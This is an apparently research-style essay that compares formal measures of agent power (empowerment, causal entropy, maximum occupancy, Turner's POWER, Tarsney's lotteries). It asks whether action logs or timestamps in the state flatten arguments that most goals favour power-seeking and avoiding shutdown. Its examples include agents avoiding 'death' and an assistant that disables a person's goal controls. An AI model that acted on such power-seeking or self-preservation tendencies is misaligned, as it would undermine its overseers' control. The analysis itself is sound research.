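| State history | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Action log | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The hub has 2 bits because the robot can end in any of four states. With a state history, the final state also records the eight stops before the last one, so the hub has nine choices worth 2 bits each, or 18 bits. With an action log, the corridor and the off state also have 18 bits. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the general rule that an agent with N actions has Nⁿ sequences of length n, and its empowerment is at its maximum if each sequence leads to a different final state. An action log makes every sequence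 end in a different state, so it maximizes empowerment in any world.

The problem is easier to see if the hub moves the robot at random, whatever the robot does. The robot's actions then carry no information about where it goes, so its empowerment is 0 bits with plain states, timestamps or state histories. The option counts stay the same, because the robot could still end up in any of the four states. With an action log, empowerment is still 18 bits, because the log records every action exactly, however random the rest of the world is.

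In the original formalism, S is the agent's sensor reading, and the agent's memory is a separate variable. A log in the robot's memory therefore adds nothing to its empowerment, but the same log on a screen in front of its camera adds 18 bits.

### When the arrival time is random

The argument about timestamps applies only when the arrival time is fixed, and in a recent version of empowerment it isn't. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) measure influence over the state at a random future moment, k steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. They also let the agent choose among policies that react to the state, rather than among fixed action sequences.

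A timestamp can raise empowerment when the arrival time is random. For γ = 0.9 and an episode that never ends, the hub has about 1.63 bits with plain states and 1.8 bits with timestamps. If the robot ends up in its starting state, only the timestamp shows whether it chose to stay there or hasn't moved yet. The corridor and the off state have 0 bits either way.

The ranking stays the same here, but adding time to the state can change it. Suppose a robot chooses a red or a blue room on its first move, and the world then keeps swapping it between the two. At a random moment, the room's colour gives almost no information about the robot's choice, so its empowerment is about 0.002 bits. If the state includes the time, the first room can be worked out from the current one, and empowerment rises to 0.9 bits. A second robot chooses a room once and stays where it lands, but 10% of the time it lands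 in the room it didn't choose. Its empowerment is about 0.48 bits whether or not the state includes the time, so adding time moves it from first place to second.

Ji and colleagues also prove that, in small discrete worlds, a state's empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent there can adapt to a reward function it learns about later. The proof assumes an isotropic distribution of rewards, one that treats all directions in the space of reward functions alike. They show that under other distributions, a highly empowered state may allow no adaptation at all. The off state with an action log is an example if rewards depend only on where the robot is. Its empowerment is as high as the number of actions allows, but nothing the robot does there can increase its reward.

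### Empowerment over histories

The 2013 introduction mentions a variant called interleaved empowerment, in which the outcome includes sensor readings taken before some of the actions. A footnote calls its interpretation "slightly subtle", because the outcome then partly captures the richness of the action sequences themselves. The 18 bits in the table are an example of this.

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define empowerment over whole sequences on purpose. Their agents and environments exchange actions and observations, and either side may respond to everything that has happened so far. They build on a definition by Capdepuy, which takes the maximum, over all agents, of the directed information from actions to observations:

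I(A₁:ₙ → O₁:ₙ) = Σᵢ I(A₁:ᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁:ᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the information that the actions so far provide about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations already provide. The total measures how much the agent can steer the sequence of observations as it unfolds. An action that doesn't affect any observation adds nothing to the total, so the total isn't a count of action sequences.

If the robot observes its plain state, the hub gets 2 bits at each of nine steps, for a total of 18, and the corridor and the off state get 0. These match the table's values for state histories, even though the states here are plain. Adding a timestamp or the full observation history to each observation doesn't change these values, because the formula already conditions on earlier observations. But adding the latest action to each observation raises the corridor and the off state to 18 bits, the same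 as the hub.

Abel and colleagues say that their definition of empowerment reduces to the original when agents can't react to what they observe. Their formula for the original uses only the last observation, and if that formula is what they mean, the hub is a counterexample. The robot can steer around the hub without feedback, but its empowerment is 18 bits over the whole sequence of observations and 2 bits over the last one.

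The general definition can also measure influence over a chosen stretch of observations, but choosing only the last observation doesn't recover the original measure either. Suppose the robot's first action locks it into one of four rooms. The robot has 2 bits of empowerment under the original measure, but 0 bits under the general definition applied to the last observation, because the room is already known from the earlier observations.

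*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses directed information to examine what an AI assistant would do if it maximised a person's empowerment. In a deterministic world, this form of empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable state trajectories. Its upper bound is the number of steps times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions, and an action log produces exactly that value.

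They give an example in which maximising this measure leads to a bad choice. A person has one of four goals and three steps to reach it. The assistant can make the controls for the goals work, or it can disable them and switch on a board of seven toggles unrelated to any goal. With the board, the person has eight distinguishable options at every step (flip one toggle or change nothing), which gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With the goal controls, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times or reach none, which gives 13 trajectories, or log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore switches on the board and leaves the person unable to achieve any of the goals.

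The assistant prefers the board even when the measure uses only the final state, so counting trajectories is not the only cause. The board can end in 64 positions (those with at most three toggles flipped), for 6 bits, while the goal controls allow five final states, for about 2.3 bits. An action log is a more extreme case of the same problem, because it works like a toggle board that is switched on everywhere, even in the off state. The board is a real object that somebody might care about, but the log exists only because the modeller added it.

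### Measures that count paths on purpose

Some theories treat the number of future paths as what matters. Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed in 2013 that a "causal entropic force" can make simple systems behave in ways that look intelligent. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) describes the force as pushing a system towards states from which more paths through the future are available. The quantity behind it is causal entropy, which is the uncertainty about which path the system will take within a time horizon:

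S(x) = −Σ p(path | x) log p(path | x)

If all paths are equally likely, causal entropy is the logarithm of the number of paths. Over nine steps, a robot that moves at random has a causal entropy of 18 bits in the hub and 0 in the corridor and the off state. These are again the values for state histories. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) uses causal entropy only to describe how many futures remain open in a toy model of a poverty trap, without claiming that anything maximises it.

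Path counts can be the same from every state even without an action log. *Comment* (2013), a reply to Wissner-Gross and Freer, points out that the path entropy of a Markov process is the sum of contributions from each time step. If the noise is the same in every state, these contributions don't depend on where the system starts, so the causal entropy is equal everywhere, and in discrete time the force is zero.

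For example, suppose the robot can move north, south, east or west on an endless square grid. The grid and the hub both have four distinct successors at every step, so both have 18 bits of causal entropy over nine random moves. After nine moves, the robot can be in any of 4 places in the hub or 100 on the grid, so nine-step empowerment with plain states is 2 bits in the hub and about 6.6 bits on the grid. The path count is the same in both because it counts two routes to the same place as separate options.

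The reply also notes that absorbing walls can break the tie. A path that hits such a wall ends there, so a system that starts near the wall has fewer futures than one that starts further away.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, turn path counting into a theory of behaviour. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent has no external reward. It chooses its policy to maximise

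V(s) = E Σₜ γᵗ [α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ)]

The first entropy measures the variety in the agent's choices, and the second measures the unpredictability of what the world does next. The weights α and β set how much each counts. The paper proves that entropy is the only measure of this kind that assigns rarer transitions a higher value, varies smoothly and adds up along a path.

In a deterministic world the second term is zero. With α = 1 and entropy in bits, the best achievable value satisfies

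V(s) = log₂ Σₐ 2^(γV(s′))

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. If every state has four actions, this becomes V = 2 + γV, which is 20 bits for γ = 0.9. The value is the same in the corridor, the hub and the off state, even though the states are plain.

Adding a timestamp, a state history or an action log to the state doesn't change this value. The robot's choices stay the same, and the old state, the action and the new plain state already determine the added entry. So the principle passes the test that option counts fail, but only because it gives every action full credit, whether or not the action does anything.

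Yet the simulated agents in Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' work don't treat being alive and being dead alike. In one experiment, an agent lives in four connected rooms with food in the corners, loses a unit of energy at every step, and dies when it runs out. It wanders through all the rooms but heads straight for food when its energy is low, although it gets no reward for eating. It does this because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give a living agent up to nine actions, with fewer next to a wall, and a dead agent only one, which is to do nothing. A single action has no entropy, so death is worth 0. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) still explains the survival behaviour this way: the agent avoids terminal states because it can generate no more path entropy there.

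One variant removes this difference by replacing the entropy of the agent's choices with their entropy relative to a uniform choice among the available actions, H(A | s) − log |A(s)|. The agent's maximum score is then 0 in every state, which it gets by acting uniformly at random. It has no reason to prefer nine actions to one, and in the simulation it soon dies. Another variant gives every living state nine actions but still leaves the dead agent with one. By the formula, two living states can then differ in value only through the risk of dying later.

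The second entropy term has its own problem, because it rewards randomness that the agent doesn't control. In the experiments, one of the four rooms was noisy, so the agent jumped to a random neighbouring square whatever it did. The larger β was, the more time the agent spent in that room, although agents that looked further ahead spent less time there because they couldn't reliably reach food from it. Empowerment ranks such a room low, because actions with random results carry no information about where the agent will be.

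### Flattening needs a constant action set

An action log makes every place equal only if every place has the same number of actions. The modeller chooses that number too. This table shows how the count of complete logs responds when the number of actions changes and the physical behaviour of the three places stays the same:

| Actions in corridor, hub and off state | Corridor | Hub | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
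| 4, 4, 4 | 262,144 | 262,144 | 262,144 |
| 4, 4, 1 | 262,144 | 262,144 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 1 | 1 | 262,144 | 1 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 1,953,125 | 262,144 | 1 |

With one action in the corridor and one in the off state, the log gives the same counts as a state history. This is reasonable, because each remaining action has an effect that no other available action has. In the last row, adding a fifth action with the same effect as the other four puts the corridor well ahead of the hub.

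The maximum occupancy principle has the same weakness. Suppose the corridor has four actions in each of its first nine states and one in its last. For γ = 0.9, the formula gives about 12.3 bits at the start of the corridor, all from choosing between actions with identical effects.

Empowerment with plain states doesn't have this problem, because extra actions with identical effects lead to no new states. For their comparison, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues kept the usual empowerment setup, in which the agent can choose to walk into a wall and stays where it is. They note that removing such actions would give similar predictions.

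The same paper has a simplified formula for deterministic worlds that counts different effects instead of actions, by identifying each action with the state it leads to. If several actions lead to the same state, the simplified formula counts them once, while the general formula counts each of them. For the off state with four actions, the general formula gives 20 bits and the simplified one gives 0, which is the better result. But this improvement depends on the states being plain. If the state includes an action log, the four actions lead to four different augmented states, and the simplified formula also gives 20 bits.

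## Average optimal value and the share of goals that favour keeping options

Option counts and empowerment measure how many outcomes an agent can bring about. Average optimal value measures how well the agent could do from a state, averaged over many possible goals. Unlike option counts, it ranks the hub above the corridor and the off state whether or not states include a clock. But adding a clock can reverse its ranking of two states when one offers a permanent choice and the other offers a choice that the agent can make again at every step.

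### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from V*_R(s, γ), the attainable value of reward function R from state s, and average it over a distribution D of reward functions. This average has two faults as a measure of power. It includes R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't influence any more. It also tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Their measure, POWER, corrects both:

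POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Future rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). The factor in front therefore turns the total into a weighted average, so POWER is on the same scale as a single reward.

The simplest choice of D draws rewards independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The best of k such values is k/(k + 1) on average, which is 1/2 for one value, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. In the three-room house, a robot that can wait can settle in any room if it starts in the hall or the kitchen, so both have a POWER of 3/4 as γ approaches 1, while the cellar has a POWER of 1/2. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that two states always have equal POWER in this limit if the agent can get from each to the other with certainty.

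The ranking can depend on D. If a house had two cellars that both locked behind the robot, and D rewarded only the first, the first would have more POWER than the second. But as γ approaches 1, no D with bounded rewards can give a cellar more POWER than the hall. Turner proves that, in this limit, a state has at least as much POWER as any state the agent can reach from it with certainty.

### What "most goals" means

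Turner and colleagues avoid choosing one distribution by comparing each reward function with its permuted variants, which give the same rewards to different states. They call the set of variants an orbit. They say that most reward functions favour a over b if, in every orbit, at least as many variants strictly favour a as strictly favour b.

Suppose an agent must go to state x or state y. From x it can move to any of three absorbing states, where it then stays forever. From y it can switch to a second state and back, or stay in either one, for as long as it likes. If only long-run average reward matters, the agent does best by ending up in the state with the highest reward among five, three on x's side and two on y's. Five different rewards can be assigned to these states in 120 ways. The highest reward is on x's side in 72 of these variants, so 60% of them favour x. In deterministic cases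 like this, if one choice leads to n possible final outcomes and the other to m different ones, at least n/(n + m) of the variants favour the first choice, counting ties in its favour.

This is a count of reward functions. It can be read as a probability only if all the variants are equally likely, and Turner and colleagues note that designers may be more likely to specify some variants than others.

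An action that leads to more POWER isn't always the one that most goals favour, because POWER depends on how much the agent could get on average, not on how often an action is optimal. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with 2/3, but with uniform IID rewards, going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. The northern state gives access to everything the north-eastern state does and one more place to settle, but going north is a detour unless the agent wants that extra place.

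### A formula for POWER

Turner gives an exact formula for states he calls time-uniform. Let Reach(s, t) be the set of states the agent can be in exactly t steps after s. In a deterministic environment, s is time-uniform if, at every t ≥ 1, the states in Reach(s, t) either all have the same successors or each lead only to themselves. With IID rewards from a distribution X,

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γ^(t−1) E[max of |Reach(s, t)| draws from X]

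where the sum starts at t = 1. The formula works because the agent never has to give up a good reward now for a better one later. If all the states it could be in have the same successors, it can take the best one without losing anything. If they are all absorbing, the best one stays the best. For a state that isn't time-uniform, the right-hand side is only an upper bound, because no agent can do better than to be in the best state of Reach(s, t) at every t.

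The hub, the corridor and the off state are all time-uniform. The hub offers four states at every step and the other two offer one, so with uniform rewards the hub's POWER is 4/5 and the others' is 1/2. Timestamps don't change these values because the formula, like empowerment, counts the states available at one moment.

### A permanent choice against a repeated one

States x and y are time-uniform too. Without timestamps, x has a POWER of 3/4 and y has 2/3 for every γ, including in the limit as γ approaches 1.

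If we add timestamps and give each state an independent reward at each time, state y is still time-uniform, because both states in the pair at one time lead to both states at the next. The agent takes the better of two new rewards at every step and still averages 2/3.

State x is no longer time-uniform. Each absorbing state has become a line of timestamped states with unrelated rewards, and the agent can't leave a line after choosing it. Over n steps, the agent gets the best of three averages, each over n independent rewards. These averages get closer to 1/2 as n grows, so choosing the best one helps less. For large n, the score is about 1/2 + 0.244/√n.

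| Steps after x or y | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.642 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.577 | 0.667 |
| 100 | 0.524 | 0.667 |

The ranking by average optimal value reverses at the third step. The share of reward functions that favour x at the fork changes even more, from 60% without timestamps to about a fifth with them over ten steps, and almost none over a hundred. If the horizon is infinite and later rewards are discounted, the average optimal value of x also falls as γ rises, to about 0.556 at γ = 0.9.

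Timestamped IID rewards describe goals that reward each moment independently. Such a goal might give a high reward for being in the kitchen at step 4, a low one at step 5 and a high one again at step 6. An agent with this kind of goal benefits from being able to move and has little use for a permanent choice, since no place stays good. In the house, the hall scores 3/4 without timestamps because the agent can lock itself in the cellar for good, which is useful if the cellar is always the best room. With timestamped rewards and a long horizon, the hall scores only 2/3, the same as if the cellar didn't exist.

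Most goals that people would give a robot are somewhere between these two cases. Suppose half of each reward is fixed for the ordinary state and the other half is redrawn at every step. Over a long horizon, x then scores 0.625 and y about 0.617. Which state is more powerful depends on how long the agent's preferences last. Adding a clock and then drawing IID rewards assumes that they last only one step, even if the modeller hasn't considered the question. If the rewards depend only on the ordinary state, x still scores 3/4 after the clock is added.

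The scores also depend on how the episode ends. The numbers in the table are averages over the n steps, but as γ approaches 1, POWER depends only on what happens after the last step. If every path leads to one shared final state, all states score 1/2. If each timestamped state in the last layer repeats forever, x has three possible endings and y has two, so they have their original scores of 3/4 and 2/3. Therefore x can score below, level with or above y, depending on which of the three clocked models of the same world is used.

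### With an action log, every state scores the same

Suppose the world is deterministic, the agent has k actions in every state, and each state includes a log of all actions so far. Give every augmented state an independent reward from the same distribution. Let W be the best discounted total the agent can collect after a given state. Then

W = max over k actions of (R′ + γW′)

where R′ is the reward of the next augmented state and W′ is the best total after that. The k branches never meet, so the k terms are independent. The recursion is the same everywhere because it doesn't contain the transition rule. W therefore has the same distribution in every state with the same number of steps left, and so POWER is the same too. Each of the k actions is best with probability 1/k.

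State histories without actions have a different effect. The three lines from x stay lines, while the histories from y branch in two at every step. This table gives the scores over a long horizon, with uniform rewards and three actions in every state:

| What the rewards depend on | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Plain state | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| State and time | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| State history | 0.50 | 0.82 |
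| Action log | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The off state also scores 0.88 with an action log, which is more than x scores in the plain model, even though actions taken there still have no effect outside the log. The high score comes from the number of logs, since an agent that can choose among exponentially many independent sequences of rewards will find a good one.

The tie requires every state to have the same number of continuations, which chess positions do not. Beal and Smith had a chess program search ahead but score the positions at the end of its search at random. Deeper searches still beat shallower ones, and they tended to choose moves that gave the program's pieces more mobility. A move that leads to more positions gets more random draws, so its best draw tends to be higher. Having more moves available is also an advantage in chess, so random scores produced sensible play. If every position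 had the same number of continuations and no two lines of play ever met, the program would be equally likely to choose any move.

### The pixel-flipping environment

Turner compares three kinds of goal in one small world. An agent looks at a black-and-white image through a webcam for 50 steps, and each action flips one pixel. If its first action flips pixel 1, the agent "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. After any other first action, it can keep flipping pixels until the end. Turner compares flipping pixel 1 first with flipping pixel 2 first.

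A utility function over observation histories gives a number to each complete sequence of images. If the agent flips pixel 1, it dies and can only get one history. If it flips pixel 2, it has 49 actions left. With an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each action can flip any of 10,000 pixels, and the images record which one, so the agent can produce 10,000⁴⁹ = 10¹⁹⁶ histories. Shuffling any utility function's values among all these histories, including the death history, gives variants of that function. If the values are all different, the highest one is equally likely to land on each history, so it lands on the death history in only 1 of every 10¹⁹⁶ + 1 shuffles. At least 10¹⁹⁶/(10¹⁹⁶ + 1) of the variants therefore favour staying alive, again counting ties as favouring it.

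The same argument works when the first choice limits the agent without killing it. If flipping pixel 1 leaves the agent able to flip only the first two pixels, it has 2⁴⁹ histories left, about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Turner gives odds of at least 10¹⁸² to 1 in favour of the other choice, but he rounds 2⁴⁹ down to 10¹⁴, which makes the odds too high. The correct odds are still overwhelming, at about 1.8 × 10¹⁸¹ to 1.

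If the utility function depends on the actions as well as the images, each sequence of actions counts as a different history, and the dead agent can still choose actions. The two first choices then lead to 10¹⁹⁶ histories each. Swapping each history that begins with pixel 1 with one that begins with pixel 2 turns a utility function that strictly favours dying into one that strictly favours staying alive, and vice versa. Applying the swap twice restores the original function, so it pairs the two kinds of function exactly. There is therefore no instrumental convergence, and Turner expects optimal behaviour under such utility functions to look like random twitching.

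The third kind is a reward function over states. In Turner's example, the state includes a four-pixel image, the time and whether the agent is alive. The agent maximises its average reward, and the state reached at the last step repeats for ever, so only that final state affects the average. There are far fewer final states than histories. Dying leads to one final state. Turner counts 16 for the living agent, one for each way of colouring four pixels, and concludes that at least 16/17 of the variants favour staying alive.

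That count is too high. The agent has to flip exactly one pixel at every step, so the number of white pixels alternates between odd and even. After a fixed number of flips from a known starting image, only half of the 16 images are possible. The living agent therefore has 8 possible final states, and the bound is 8/9, or about 89%, instead of 94%. All 16 would be possible if the agent could also choose to flip nothing. Turner's conclusion still holds, since most variants favour staying alive and the effect remains much weaker than for observation histories.

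For the four-pixel image, the comparison looks like this:

| What the utility depends on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after staying alive | Share that favours staying alive | Turner's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and images | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 1/2 | No convergence |
| Images only | 1 | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | All but 1 in 3.2 × 10²⁹ | Strong |
| Final state, through average reward | 1 | 8 | 8/9 | Moderate |

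The "moderate" result depends on the last state repeating forever, as it did for x and y. Suppose instead that all 50 steps count equally and every timestamped state has an independent uniform reward. The dead agent gets one unrelated reward per step and averages about 0.5, while the living agent can average at least 0.8 by choosing the best of four new states at every step. Fewer than one in a billion of these reward functions would favour dying. Rewards over states can therefore produce anything from moderate to very strong convergence, depending on which steps count.

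### When the world is partly random

Turner suspects that randomness would not restore any interesting convergence for goals that depend on actions as well as observations, but he leaves the question open. The swapping argument fails in many worlds with random outcomes. Suppose flipping pixel 1 is followed by one of three coloured lights at random, and flipping pixel 2 by one of two. The first action can then lead to three histories and the second to only two, so no relabelling of histories can turn one action's probability distribution into the other's. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the conditions of their theorems hard to satisfy.

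A small example in Turner's thesis shows how random transitions can make one action more likely to be optimal than another. An agent has three actions. The first leads to state 1, the third leads to state 3, and the second leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. If rewards are uniformly distributed and the agent cares only about the next step, the first action is optimal with probability 5/12, the third with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 1/4. The second action is optimal least often because its value is the average of two rewards, and averages are less often extreme. If each action led deterministically to a different state, each would be optimal with probability 1/3.

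This effect also appears when the state includes an action log, and it can make being switched off look like an advantage. Suppose a robot has one step left and two actions. If it is off, its screen stays blank and each action leads to one certain log, so its optimal value is the larger of two uniform draws, which averages 0.667. If it is on, it is in a noisy room, and the log also records a random reading of heads or tails after each action. Each action's value is then the average of two uniform draws, and the larger of two such averages has a mean of only 0.617. About 59% of IID utility functions favour being off.

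Turner's guess is therefore too strong if it is meant to cover every random world. Convergence can return, and here it favours switching off over staying on. The result depends on the readings stopping when the robot is off. If the same random readings continued and the log still recorded them, the two choices would tie again.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses a different method, decision theory, and finds a similar preference for predictability. An agent with random desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, and towards choices that give it more choices later. Gallow calls an agent biased towards a choice if it makes that choice with a probability above 1/N when it has N choices, so the effect can be small.

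These two biases can conflict. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow says that if an early action gives the agent more choices later, more of its complete plans begin with that action, but those plans tend to be less predictable, which counts against them. Asked about power-seeking plans, Gallow has "no idea which of these biases will win out". In a deterministic world with a log, the number of plans is equal and nothing is left to chance, so neither bias remains.

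### From reward functions to trained systems

All these results assume that the agent finds the best policy for whatever reward function it has. Turner and colleagues point out that this can overstate the agent's power. For example, there is a policy that picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that a person at a ticket machine has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows.

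In their example, an agent has an enormous number of actions. At one state, half of them lead to one absorbing state and half to another. At a second state, one action leads to a third absorbing state, one leads to a fourth, and all the rest lead to a fifth. If rewards are uniformly distributed and value is the long-run average reward, an agent that knows the whole environment scores 2/3 at the first state and 3/4 at the second. An agent that hasn't found the two rare actions scores 2/3 and 1/2. What the agent knows can therefore reverse the ranking of the two states, as a clock can, though here the agent's situation has really changed.

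In May 2023 Turner raised a more basic objection to his own work, in a note added to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thinks it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. In most reinforcement learning, reward is a signal that adjusts the network during training, and the trained system need not pursue reward or behave optimally for it. If 8/9 of reward functions favour staying alive, that doesn't mean 8/9 of trained systems would try to stay alive.

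The objection affects forecasts that treat a random reward function as a random trained system's goal, but not POWER as a description of what an agent could achieve from a state. Turner's follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drops the assumption of optimality and considers any decision procedure that a change of parameters can redirect towards other outcomes. It finds that this property is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies in a range of procedures, including some that learn by interacting with an environment. The argument still compares sets of outcomes, so its result depends on whether two runs that differ only in their action logs count as one outcome or two.

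## Is the state representation a free choice?

In online comment threads, Turner argued with Ofer, a writer on the AI Alignment Forum, about whether modellers are free to choose the state representation. Ofer thinks they are, and that POWER therefore depends on arbitrary decisions, while Turner thinks the agent's design determines what a state contains.

### Ofer's argument

Ofer's first example is a student who writes about every action they take in a blog that nobody reads. A modeller can include the blog in the state or leave it out. The general argument has five steps:

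1. Anyone can add an inert action log, one that influences nothing else, to any environment.
2. If every state has the same actions, the state graph then becomes a regular tree.
3. With IID rewards, POWER is the same everywhere on such a tree.
4. A log that influences nothing should not change whether instrumental convergence holds.
5. So POWER needs a well-chosen distribution of rewards, and "IID over states" isn't good enough.

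The first three steps are nearly right. The second requires a deterministic world. The third is true of states with the same number of steps left, as the previous section showed, and an agent only chooses between such states. Ofer's argument needs only a finite tree whose last states repeat forever, so Turner's early objection that his theorems don't cover infinite state spaces doesn't apply.

Turner first responded to the rest by saying that weird modelling choices produce weird results. He also doubted that the result was so counterintuitive, given what the model contains. His later replies are more specific.

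### The agent's inputs and outputs

Turner says he used to think his results depended on subjective modelling but changed his mind. In one of his examples, an agent can go down to a single absorbing state, or go right and eventually settle in any of three others. If only long-run average reward matters, 3/4 of the variants of a typical reward function favour going right. But if someone models the lower state as a million states that look alike, all but about 3 in a million variants favour going down.

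Turner argues that the state representation is not a free choice. Engineers train an agent using particular formats for its observations and actions. If the next observation depends only on the current observation and action, these formats and the environment's behaviour determine the whole rewardless MDP.

He illustrates this with Pac-Man. If the agent cares enough about the future, most reward functions favour avoiding the red ghost, because being caught leads to a game-over state that never changes. If that state were really an enormous number of states, such as five googolplex, most reward functions would favour dying at once. But this would require the agent's encoding to distinguish that many versions of the game-over screen, which it does not.

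This answers the claim about the ghost well, but it doesn't rule out logs, because some agents really do have them. Ofer describes a sales chatbot whose state is all the text that it and the customer have written so far. Ofer says that if this text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, POWER with IID rewards is constant.

Turner agrees and sees no problem. Whether the program keeps writing to a closed window is a fact about the program. But two chatbots could behave identically until the customer leaves and make the same sales, and POWER could be flat for only one of them. Turner argues that the encoding determines which reward functions we can express, so a theory of goals should reflect it. That makes sense if POWER summarises the goals a particular agent could have, but less sense if it is supposed to measure how much influence the agent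 has over anything outside the chat window.

The encoding can also add time to the state. If a ghost's next move depends on a hidden timer, the current screen isn't enough to predict the next one. A designer can restore the Markov property by including that timer in the state.

### Shimi's objection

Adam Shimi, another forum writer, agreed with Turner's conclusion but not his reason for it. Somebody has to choose the interface between agent and world before the world can fix the rest. For example, Pac-Man could have three states: the start, caught by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Each choice then leads to one final state, so avoiding the ghost no longer counts as power-seeking.

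Shimi thinks practical needs narrow the choice of state representation. Anyone who wants good performance would reject his own example, because an agent with three states would play badly, and anyone who wants a simple, usable model would reject Ofer's. He expects the reasonable models in between to lead to mostly the same conclusions about power-seeking, even though no single one is correct.

Turner replied that the encoding doesn't have to be unique. To forecast what an agent will do, we start from the real environment, consider the encodings engineers might use, choose a distribution over the goals they might assign under each encoding, and apply the theory. Uncertainty about the encoding is then ordinary uncertainty about what people will build. He also thought it plausible, but did not claim, that the encoding makes little difference in practice.

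This answers Shimi on forecasting. But the recipe requires a suitable distribution of goals for each encoding, which is very close to Ofer's fifth step. Whether the encoding matters much depends on that distribution, because a log changes POWER only if the goals can depend on the log.

The recipe also doesn't cover every use of these measures. The designer of a side-effect penalty has to decide which differences the penalty should count, not predict what someone else's agent will do. And if an AI assistant is supposed to preserve a person's power, no engineer has specified that person's states.

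### Carrying the goals across

Turner's best reply starts with the goals instead of the encoding. Take a distribution D over reward functions for the plain states, and suppose that most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. Now add the log, but keep the same goals. Let φ be the map that removes the log from a state σ, and let D′ be the distribution of the translated reward functions

R′(σ) = R(φ(σ))

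The log doesn't affect what the agent can do or what it earns, so the best achievable value from σ is the same as from φ(σ). Therefore

POWER_D′(σ, γ) = POWER_D(φ(σ), γ)

and exactly as many goals favour avoiding shutdown as before.

The translated rewards are no longer IID, because states that differ only in their logs always get the same reward. In the three-room house with two actions, there are 1,024 logs after ten moves. Under an IID distribution over logged states, a separate reward is drawn for each log, whereas under the translated distribution only three rewards are drawn, one for each room.

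This shows what is wrong with step 4. Adding the log changes nothing if the goals stay the same, but then step 3 doesn't apply. Step 3 does apply if the goals range over everything the new states can distinguish, but in that case adding the log has also changed the goals. Ofer is right that an inert log shouldn't matter, though it does matter, as Turner says, to an agent with random preferences about the log. Step 5 holds in both cases, since something other than the state graph has to determine which goals count.

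Turner's method of counting permuted variants doesn't avoid this. Suppose the robot starts in the hall and makes three moves, and its goal gives a different value to each room it could end in. If the states are rooms, the goal has six variants. If each state also includes a log, there are eight final states: two in the kitchen, one in the hall and five in the cellar. Shuffling the values among these eight gives 168 different goals, and only the original depends on the room alone. The other five goals about rooms aren't in the set. For instance, swapping the values of the kitchen and the cellar would give the kitchen's value to five final states instead of two, but shuffling doesn't change how many states have each value.

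### The same problem without MDPs

The problem doesn't depend on independent rewards either. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses finite decision trees whose outcomes come from a fixed finite set. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over those outcomes. Tarsney does not require utilities to be independent, but assumes that an unknown agent's utility function comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance, and gives probability zero to complete indifference.

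He proves that if the lotteries available in one situation are a proper subset of those available in another, such an agent is more likely to choose the second. Suppose the robot can wait, and the outcome is the room it ends in. From the hall it can bring about every outcome it could from the cellar, and others too, so the hall gives it more power.

If the outcome is the complete action log, neither situation includes the other, because the logs that lead through the cellar form a separate set from those that don't. But the two sets are the same size when the same number of moves remain, and relabelling the logs turns one set of lotteries into the other. By Tarsney's results, the agent is then equally likely to choose either.

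Tarsney's argument for survival also depends on how much detail outcomes include. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, and Tarsney supposes that a living agent could get the same one by doing nothing. This treats "destroyed" and "alive but idle" as leading to the same outcome. If outcomes include whether the agent is alive, the destroyed agent's lottery is no longer among the living agent's options.

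Tarsney acknowledges that the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty may be impossible to have if outcomes are distinguished finely enough. Action logs are an extreme case, because an agent with four available actions permanently loses access to three quarters of the complete logs on its first move.

Gallow's framework allows outcomes of this kind too. In what Gallow calls a grand-world decision, each possible world specifies which act the agent chose, so two different acts never lead to the same world. An agent with random desires about such worlds may care about the act itself, whatever its effects.

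Tarsney leaves preferences about one's own actions mostly for later work. He suggests that if we know nothing about them, an aversion to power-seeking is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still choose more power on balance. This argument holds if the agent's preferences about actions are simply added to an independent set of preferences about outcomes, because they then weaken the tendency to choose more power without reversing it. If the agent instead has one set of random preferences over complete action sequences, it has no such tendency.

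### What coherent preferences imply

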